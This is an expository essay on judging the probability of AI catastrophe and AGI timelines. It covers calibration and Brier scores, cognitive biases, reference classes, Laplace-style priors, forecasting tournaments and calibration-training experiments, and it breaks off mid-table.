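# Correcting one's own biases with outside data when judging AI risk

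## Calibration, its measurement and the biases at issue

People who work on artificial intelligence, or who plan a career or a policy around it, often estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened and no formula gives the probability, so the estimate rests on judgement, and psychologists have found that people misjudge risks in fairly predictable ways. Someone whose estimate is 20% may reasonably wonder how much of it comes from evidence and how much from personal bias. Prominent researchers disagree too widely to settle the matter. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI (human extinction or something comparably final) at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero.

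One way to correct for bias is to check a personal estimate against outside data, such as records of comparable events or other people's forecasts. Testing whether this helps requires a way to measure how good a set of probabilities is.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single forecast is hard to mark right or wrong, since a 70% forecast may have been sound even if the event didn't happen, so checking calibration requires a long list of forecasts.

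Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and gives nobody a reason to take an umbrella on one day and leave it at home on another. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. (Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known, which is a different use of the word.)

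The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events, and six of them happen. Each event that happens adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each that doesn't adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The score is the average, (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. If the forecaster had said 60% every time, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the penalty for miscalibration, and it equals the squared gap between the stated 80% and the actual 60%, or (0.8 − 0.6)².

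A better-informed forecaster might give 80% to five of the events, of which four happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. This person is as well calibrated as the one who said 60% throughout, but has also sorted the likelier events from the less likely ones, and scores 0.20. The general rule is:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of events that happened. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, resolution is the average squared difference between each group's hit rate and b.

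| Forecasts for ten events, six of which happen | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four happen), 40% for five (two happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The last term of the formula depends only on the events, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If 2% of the events on a list happen, anyone who says "2%" for every event scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no skill at telling one case from another. Some studies use an older version of the score that adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening. That version runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every figure given here, so 0.28 becomes 0.56.

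### Biases that move an estimate of AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, reviewed much of the relevant psychology in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He described experiments on such things as floods, insurance and word counts, and argued that the same errors affect judgements about human extinction. The experiments are evidence about people in general, and applying them to AI rests mostly on his argument, which is plausible.

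Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme, or ranges narrower, than one's accuracy warrants. It can make an estimate of AI risk too high or too low. Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero cannot both be close to what the evidence supports, and either would get a very bad Brier score if wrong. A forecast of 99% scores 0.98 if no catastrophe comes, and a forecast of zero scores 1, the worst possible, if one does. People are sometimes underconfident instead. Yudkowsky cites a small study in which 24 people choosing between two job offers gave an average probability of 66% to the offer they thought they would take, and 23 of them took it.

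People often give ranges that are too narrow because they make a single best guess before setting the bounds. Yudkowsky imagines an expert on an explosive who first guesses that a radio signal of 4,000 terawatts would set it off, then gives a lower and an upper bound. The expert moves outward from the guess until the numbers sound improbable, and stops too early. Someone who names a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) and then adds "give or take five years" is likely to make the same mistake.

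This is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a number already in view and adjust too little. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed the effect with a wheel of fortune. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 15 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not change the size of the effect.

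In judgments of AI risk, the anchor is often a published estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the economist Ezra Karger said that many people refer to Ord's forecasts even though they are one person's numbers. Seeing Ord's figure first will probably raise the estimate of a reader inclined towards 1% and lower that of a reader inclined towards 50%. Some of that movement is reasonable because Ord's estimate, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, carries information. The bias is moving further than that information justifies, which is hard to notice in oneself.

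People also judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, though disease kills about sixteen times as many. Availability can make the risk from AI seem smaller or larger. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so extinction feels remote, much as people on flood plains treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst possible. But the *Terminator* films give people a vivid picture of machines attacking humans, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the films almost as if they were historical cases.

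Vivid detail can also make an event seem more likely. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance of the same suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher probability, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. People tend to overrate long chains of events and to underrate the chance that at least one of many things happens. Seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance all succeed only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent 10% risks comes true 52% of the time. So a detailed story in which AI causes a catastrophe step by step may sound too likely, and so may a reassurance that depends on five safeguards all holding. A person who considers the possible routes to disaster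 one at a time may underrate their combined chance.

The base rate of an event is how often it has occurred in a defined set of comparable cases. People neglect it when they judge a case only on its particulars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. They found the experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Anyone convinced by a detailed argument for a particular year should probably be less confident in that year after learning this. A sceptic who is sure that progress is about to stall should probably be less confident too, if they have never checked how earlier predictions of a stall turned out.

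Motivated reasoning is the habit of being stricter with unwelcome conclusions than with welcome ones. Yudkowsky, borrowing from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, says that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that politically knowledgeable students were more prone to this bias, apparently because they could think of more objections to arguments they disliked.

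People judging AI risk can have many motives for bias. Sarma and colleagues point out that the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes largely from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise its contribution. The same researchers may have reason to play down the dangers, while someone whose grants or reputation depend on those dangers has the opposite interest. A general liking for a technology can also bias people who have no money at stake. Yudkowsky recalls that when he began to think about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He came to worry about it most only after working through the problems in much greater detail.

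Finally, one's social circle can bias judgment by making shared opinions seem like independent evidence. If ten friends all think catastrophe likely because they read the same essay, their agreement may be little more evidence than one friend's opinion. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks, which can lead to correlated errors. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them; a single survey does not show which. Either way, whether a researcher hears mostly concern or mostly indifference depends on their circle.

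### Four remedies

Knowing about a bias does not remove it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 57% of people who knew that a flood had occurred judged a city negligent for failing to prevent it. Among those also told to avoid hindsight bias, the figure was 56%. He also warns that people who learn about biases may only get better at finding them in their opponents.

The remedies considered here use data that the forecaster did not produce by introspection. One remedy is to start from a base rate. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of cases that seem comparable, and adjusts from how often the outcome occurred in it. This is called the outside view. The inside view builds a forecast from the particular features and causes of the case at hand. An outside-view forecast depends a good deal on the choice of reference class, and that choice is contentious for a technology without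 clear precedent.

A forecaster can judge the pace of AI by extending a measured trend at its past rate instead of relying on the latest headline. One such trend is the length of task that AI agents complete on their own, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the measurements that Sarma and colleagues cite. Other people's forecasts are a third source of correction. Averaging them cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares.

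Calibration training teaches forecasters to adjust their own probabilities. They give probabilities for many questions with known answers and then check the results. Someone who finds that their 80% answers are right only 65% of the time can learn to say 65% when they feel that sure. How well this habit carries over to real forecasts has to be tested experimentally.

### Superforecasters, XPT and LEAP

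The other people whose forecasts researchers consult on AI are usually experts in the field or superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024), a project that compares forecasts by language models and people, recruited 39 superforecasters and described them as having a record of accuracy on geopolitical questions. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), about 1.5% of the 14,300 participants in the Good Judgment research programme, or roughly 215 people, were superforecasters. The label reflects past results, which depend partly on luck, and it doesn't guarantee any knowledge of AI.

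The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters. Participants gave probabilities for short- and long-run threats to humanity, explained them, and had incentives to share their best arguments with the other side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

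About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament report as quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. AI risk is a prominent concern in that movement, so the experts' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than their number suggests, though this does not show that either group was wrong.

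The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Roughly once a month, it asks more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists about AI progress and its effects, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. The institute published the eighth round in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

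### Why AI risk is a hard case

A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, but people forecasting AI risk learn it late or never. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, three years after XPT, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and the next batch resolves in 2030. The questions about extinction run as far as 2100, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

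Calibration is also hard to measure for one-time events. Suppose one person gives a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 20%. If none occurs, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.04, and the first person does better because lower scores are better. But the first person would do better four times in five even if 20% had been the right probability, so one outcome is very weak evidence of who judged better. Measuring calibration requires many similar cases, and Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a one-time event that has not occurred.

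A forecaster with a good record on other questions may not be well calibrated on AI risk. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster could be well calibrated on questions like whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by a set date, but poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. Tournament organisers write unambiguous questions so that they can score the answers, but real decisions seldom come in that form. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Such evidence gives little guidance to someone deciding whether AI extinction risk is 0.1% or 5%.

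AI and expert forecasts about it change quickly. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. The leading models then clustered in the high 80s, so forecasters who had spent those years learning to predict MMLU scores had to switch to another test.

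## What base rates can say about a technology without precedent

Publishers and builders can easily find base rates because thousands of books and buildings came before theirs. But nobody has built AGI, so a forecaster must first decide which past cases are similar, and that decision can change an estimate of the danger more than a thousandfold.

### Correcting an intuitive prediction

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about similar cases. An editor judging a new novel knows its author, style and plot, and may also know how novels usually sell. People tend to rely on the particulars even when these are scanty and unreliable. Scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take despite long experience of missing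 their own deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how predictable such outcomes are, if possible from the correlation between past predictions and results.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further if outcomes are hard to predict.

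As a formula, with r for the correlation:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor has no record from which to calculate r, but thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky estimate r by doubling this rate and subtracting 1, so that guessing, which succeeds 50% of the time, gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. The editor's r is therefore 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor who did no better than chance should predict 4,000 for every book of this type.

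A similar correction applies to ranges. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one book should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. If r is 0.4, that comes to 92%, so a moderately good forecaster should give a range only 8% narrower than someone who knows nothing about the book. Most people give far narrower ranges. When they give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time.

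The procedure is hard to apply to AGI because the reference class is unclear and there is no record of past AGI forecasts and arrivals from which to calculate r. Kahneman and Tversky described some problems, such as predicting when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, as "essentially unique", and thought that experts had to judge these from the particulars alone. The arrival date of AGI looks like the same sort of problem.

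They suggested getting round the difficulty by predicting a different quantity. The percentages by which two unrelated product development projects overran their budgets are often comparable, even if their costs are not. Someone forecasting AI could likewise check how far off earlier predictions of advanced AI have been, and in which direction.

Another objection is that a forecaster who always moves towards the average will almost never predict an exceptional event. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this. A fallible forecaster who wants to catch the rare best-seller will also predict success for many books that flop, and in most situations these false alarms do more harm than the misses. With human extinction, however, a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. That is a reason to take precautions against even a small probability of extinction, but it does not make the probability larger.

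The procedure's inventors pointed out in 1977 that nobody had tested it systematically. Since then, tournament forecasters who cite comparison classes have tended to be more accurate, though mostly on geopolitical questions, where precedents are easier to find.

### The chance of something that has never happened

An event that has never occurred has an observed frequency of zero, and using that as its probability would imply that nothing new can ever happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the reverse problem when he asked how sure one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating the frequency.

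Tom Davidson adapted Laplace's rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

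Suppose that someone in 1956 gave the first year a chance of 1/k. In Davidson's preferred version, this is like having already seen k imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. After n real years of failure, the record holds one success in n + k trials. The chance of success next year is then 1/(n + k), and the chance of another failure is (n + k − 1)/(n + k). To find the chance of m more failures in a row, multiply the yearly chances:

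(n + k − 1)/(n + k) × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) × … × (n + k + m − 2)/(n + k + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves:

chance of no AGI in the next m years = (n + k − 1)/(n + k + m − 1)

The chance that AGI does arrive is whatever remains, m/(n + k + m − 1).

By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, and the end of 2036 was 16 years away. Laplace's rule sets k at 2, which gives 16/81, or about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If k is 300, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%. Both calculations use the same history of AI, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumption about k.

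Laplace's own starting assumption is a bad one here. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

A smaller first-year chance also reduces the weight of past failures. After 64 failures, someone who started at 1/2 cuts the yearly chance to 1/66, while someone who started at 1/300 cuts it only to 1/364. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a weak argument against AGI, unless one had expected quick success. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 as low as 1.5%, a forecaster has to start at about 1/1,000, which means believing in 1956 that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within a thousand years.

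Davidson used four reference classes to choose k. The third column of the table shows what each implies under the formula above.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, cautiously 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, cautiously 4% | Most informative |
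| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

The data on conjectures are the best, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The data on ambitious technologies are more relevant but poor. Davidson listed 11 scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Counting from 1956, that would put AGI at about 2031, but the list contains only successes, and including projects that failed or are still unfinished would lengthen the median. To allow for this, he assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought that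 a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and estimated that AI research had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half years of normal growth. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 and the next 16 years as about 40, and the formula gives 40/(160 + 300 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth also adds past failures, but with k at 300 the extra future trials raise the probability more than the extra failures lower it.

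Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. This required him to guess how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of research, and how much companies would spend. If the largest training run by 2036 cost $100 million, the chance of AGI was 7%, and if it cost $100 billion, the chance was 13%. His central figure for this approach was higher, at 15%, mainly because he gave half the weight to versions that count fewer failures because they start only recently, when computers approached the power of a human brain.

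His overall estimate combined the three kinds of trial and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. It was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the figure for 2060 as about 13%.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used these numbers as a starting point. He put the chance of AI that can automate scientific and technological progress at above 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He thought Davidson's figures were "not much lower" than his, which is true for 2036, but the gap is wide for 2060, where Davidson's figure is 13%. To move from 13% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about seven times as likely to appear if such AI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't.

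One reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the method, called the method useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could state. Epoch AI, the research group that published the explainer, considers the reference classes and the upward adjustments for researchers and computing power the most important parts of the framework. Davidson defends the method by arguing that the results don't depend much on treating research as repeated trials. He also simulated a process in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simple model's. That leaves the inputs as the main weakness. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for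 future research.

### Choosing the reference class

*Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) shows how quickly a reference class can become too narrow to use. Manheim, a superforecaster, considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Perhaps other dictators are a better comparison, or dictators of small countries. The most fitting class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. A broad class has plenty of data but mixes unlike cases, while a narrow one may have too few cases to be useful, a trade-off that Kahneman and Tversky also described for books.

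Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects dozens of possible base rates for catastrophe from AI. Four of the groups are below, with averages for the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 6.69% | 0.524% |
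| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction, though none has occurred | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

The base rates for newly capable species range from 0 to 67%. The 67% is the share of genera of large animals that died out after humans arrived. One of the zeros is the measured effect of introduced plant-eating mammals on island birds. Many of the values in between come from dividing the 67% by different numbers. Freitas-Groff reasoned that other great apes are also unusually intelligent and have not wiped out other animals. Spreading the 67% over the four genera of great apes gives about 17% for each, and over all 72 genera of primates, 0.9%. All three figures come from the same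 fossils and differ only in the definition of an intelligent newcomer.

None of these figures measures how often a species like ours dies out. Reading 67% as humanity's risk means treating humans as a typical genus of large animal, although humans are far more numerous and widespread than mammoths were. The causes may also differ. Hunting and disease killed many animals, while an AI might do harm in other ways, or might never compete with people as people competed with mammoths. Freitas-Groff, however, suspected that the estimates were more likely too low than too high, because an AI might improve its own intelligence.

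The two averages differ by a factor of 13 because they treat extreme values differently. Suppose one class gives a risk of 50% and another gives 0.05%. The arithmetic mean is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which Freitas-Groff used, is about 2%. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one class is right but doesn't know which, and who weights each by its chance of being right. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class gives a rough estimate of the same number. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value. The document is rough, and its main text gives 8.24% and 0.907% where its summary gives 6.69% and 0.524% for the same quantities.

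The figures for earlier inventions have a different weakness, in that they depend on how the inventions are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figures come from a formula much like Laplace's, 1/(2 + 2N), where N is the number of inventions that might have seemed threatening. Counting about nine broad categories gives 5%, and counting about eighty separate inventions gives 0.6%.

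Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. Anyone using base rates therefore has to choose the outcome as carefully as the reference class, since a person worried about losing control to AI would start from a much higher number than one worried only about extinction.

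Critics call the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to earlier inventions, the other compares it to the arrival of humans, and each has picked the class that yields the answer it already believed. Karnofsky discusses a similar problem with the claim that this century is the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that any given one is the most important looks tiny. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that chance is below one in ten million. But a future that long would also put people alive today among the very first humans, so it would be less surprising if their century mattered a great deal. Someone can reach either conclusion by choosing which fact defines the class.

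Freitas-Groff replies that some classes clearly fit better than others and that the spread of rates is informative. Listing the classes also shows what a person must believe to reach a given number. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 is treating AI much like an asteroid, while someone who puts it at 10% is probably giving a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. They can then argue about whether those comparisons hold. This is a good answer to the charge that the exercise is pointless. A person could still choose weights to suit a conclusion, but writing down the classes and weights before looking up any rates would make that harder.

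Manheim recommends consulting several reference classes instead of searching for the right one. He imagines that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI to supposedly revolutionary technologies that have yet to attract much investment, while Yudkowsky would compare it to a greatly sped-up evolution of intelligence. Commenters on the post objected that the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each class, and one offered $100 for a solution. A commenter also pointed out that the number of possible classes has no clear limit, so forecasters end up using the ones that come to mind. Availability can therefore bias the choice of base rate, which was meant to correct for such biases.

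Manheim answered that weighting reference classes is better than nothing, but that a causal model helps more. Someone who understands that share prices move almost at random will look up how much similar shares fluctuate rather than what their past prices were. The choice of similar shares then matters less. Forecasters disagree about the causal model for AI, so averaging over reference classes may be the best they can do.

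### The dispute over the phrase "outside view"

People often say they are "taking the outside view" when they have no reference class in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that forecasters should stop using the phrase. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people apply it to extending trends, deferring to surveys, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people call the outside view and the inside view both included the same well-known model of AI timelines.

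His main complaint was that these other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. His example was someone who reasons that people in their circle are biased towards expecting AGI soon, and so moves their own forecast later. Such a person may believe they are taking the outside view, but they have used intuition to choose the size of the correction and have ignored any biases that point the other way. Kokotajlo thought this could be legitimate if people described it accurately. He also reserved "reference class" for reasonably large sets of closely similar cases and called looser comparisons analogies. By that standard, most of Freitas-Groff's classes are analogies.

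In a review below the post, a reader replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to abandon those. This reader found the idea of an outside view very useful and only wanted people to pause and say which method they meant. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his stronger proposal to abandon the phrase, because he doubted that people shared an understanding of it or that its various meanings had anything important in common. Another reader thought the meanings did have something important in common, since outside-view reasoning relies on patterns and inside-view reasoning on mechanisms, and that it helps to know which an argument uses.

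The milder rule is probably enough for someone trying to correct their own bias. "The outside view puts it at 5%" could be based on a count of past cases, a survey or a hunch, and a listener needs to know which to judge how much to trust the number.

### Frequency or trend

Frequencies and trends are both outside data, but they require different assumptions. A forecaster who uses a frequency assumes that an event will remain as likely as it has been, while one who uses a trend assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate.

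Davidson's method shows what a forecaster can miss by relying on a frequency when something is changing quickly. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI in his sense did not arrive by then, so a person who followed the method would have cut their estimate by almost half. AI systems improved a great deal during the same years, but Davidson designed the method to leave such progress out. He imagined a forecaster who had lived in isolation since 1956 and heard once a year about the growth in researchers and computing power and whether AGI existed yet. He said explicitly that other evidence should then change the estimate.

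He recommended extending a trend when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so people could predict when it would pass a given level by extending the trend. Counting the years it had stayed below that level would have been a much worse guide.

For AI, the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own is a trend of this sort. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years. Agents that can now do a day's work could then do about a year and a half's work. This trend is a much better starting point for predicting what agents will do next year than any success rate for past technologies. But using it to predict a date for AGI also requires knowing what task length would amount to AGI, and people disagree about that.

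Extending a trend also involves a reference class problem, because the forecaster has to choose which series to extend and how far back to start it. In Karnofsky's example, the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and extending that record would mean continued steady growth. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up, and one projection based on the longer record has it exceeding 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065. Forecasters will find whichever record fits their existing view of AI more persuasive.

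A more elaborate model of a trend can also make a forecaster overconfident. In a discussion below his post, Manheim described people forecasting deaths from COVID-19. At first they drew a straight line, which they knew was crude, so they gave wide ranges. Later they built epidemic models, ran them a hundred times with different infection rates and got a narrow range, which they trusted because the model seemed to cover the obvious sources of error. Then schools reopened, treatments improved or people changed their behaviour, and the outcome fell outside the range. An AI forecaster who varies only the doubling time of a trend can make the same mistake, since the trend could also slow down, speed up or stop measuring what matters.

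A trend in capabilities can suggest when AI systems might become able to cause a disaster, but not how likely they are to cause one. Nobody can plot how close humanity has come to extinction by AI each year and extend the line. Estimating the probability of disaster still requires a base rate from a loose analogy, or an argument about how such systems would behave.

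## Experiments on calibration training

Forecasters who start from a base rate or trend still have to adjust that number and decide how sure to be of it. Calibration training tries to make them better at this. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for teams and their leaders, compares calibration to physical fitness because people can build both through habit, feedback and repetition. Researchers have tested whether training improves calibration using trivia questions, paintings, football matches and world politics. In most of the experiments, people became less overconfident. It is less clear whether they got better at judging what they knew or just learned to state lower confidence.

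### What trainees do

Most courses use quizzes with two kinds of question. In one, trainees decide whether a statement such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" is true, and give their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In the other, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. Then they compare their confidence with their results. A trainee whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time needs to give wider ranges.

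Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a commercial course sold by the firm Hubbard Decision Research. It takes three to four hours online and includes six quizzes with feedback. Trainees learn to answer each question in four steps:

1. Make a first estimate. For a range, start with extremely wide bounds and narrow them.
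2. Check the stated confidence against an equivalent bet.
3. Assume that the answer is wrong, think of reasons why it might be, and revise it. Psychologists call this a premortem.
4. Make any correction that earlier quiz results suggest, such as widening every range.

In the equivalent bet, a trainee who is 80% sure that the statement about Mars is true imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if it is true and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. A trainee who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number, while one who prefers to bet on the statement should raise it. The trainee repeats this until the two bets seem equally good. For a 90% range, the trainee tests each bound separately against a wheel that pays 95% of the time.

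This betting exercise helps people find out how sure they are, but it brings in no outside information, so it can't correct a belief that is wrong. It also works badly for questions about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet that it will happen.

### Feedback on performance and lessons about the subject

Learning about one's own habits of judgement has different effects from learning about the subject of the quiz. In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 training sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. After every session they showed each person how their confidence compared with their accuracy and discussed the results for five to ten minutes. Calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first session, but resolution, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, did not. People learned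 from the feedback how often they were right, which did not help them work out which answers were right.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared the two kinds of learning directly. ("Discrimination" is another word for resolution.) They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two named periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides had been hard for an earlier group, and half had been easy.

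Stone and Opel then randomly assigned the students to three groups for a 45-minute session. One group saw graphs of their own calibration and got a few minutes of individual advice, another had a half-hour lesson in art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone judged 100 new slides. The table gives results before and after training. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence. Higher resolution is better.

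| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Resolution, hard slides | Resolution, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on performance (29 students) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
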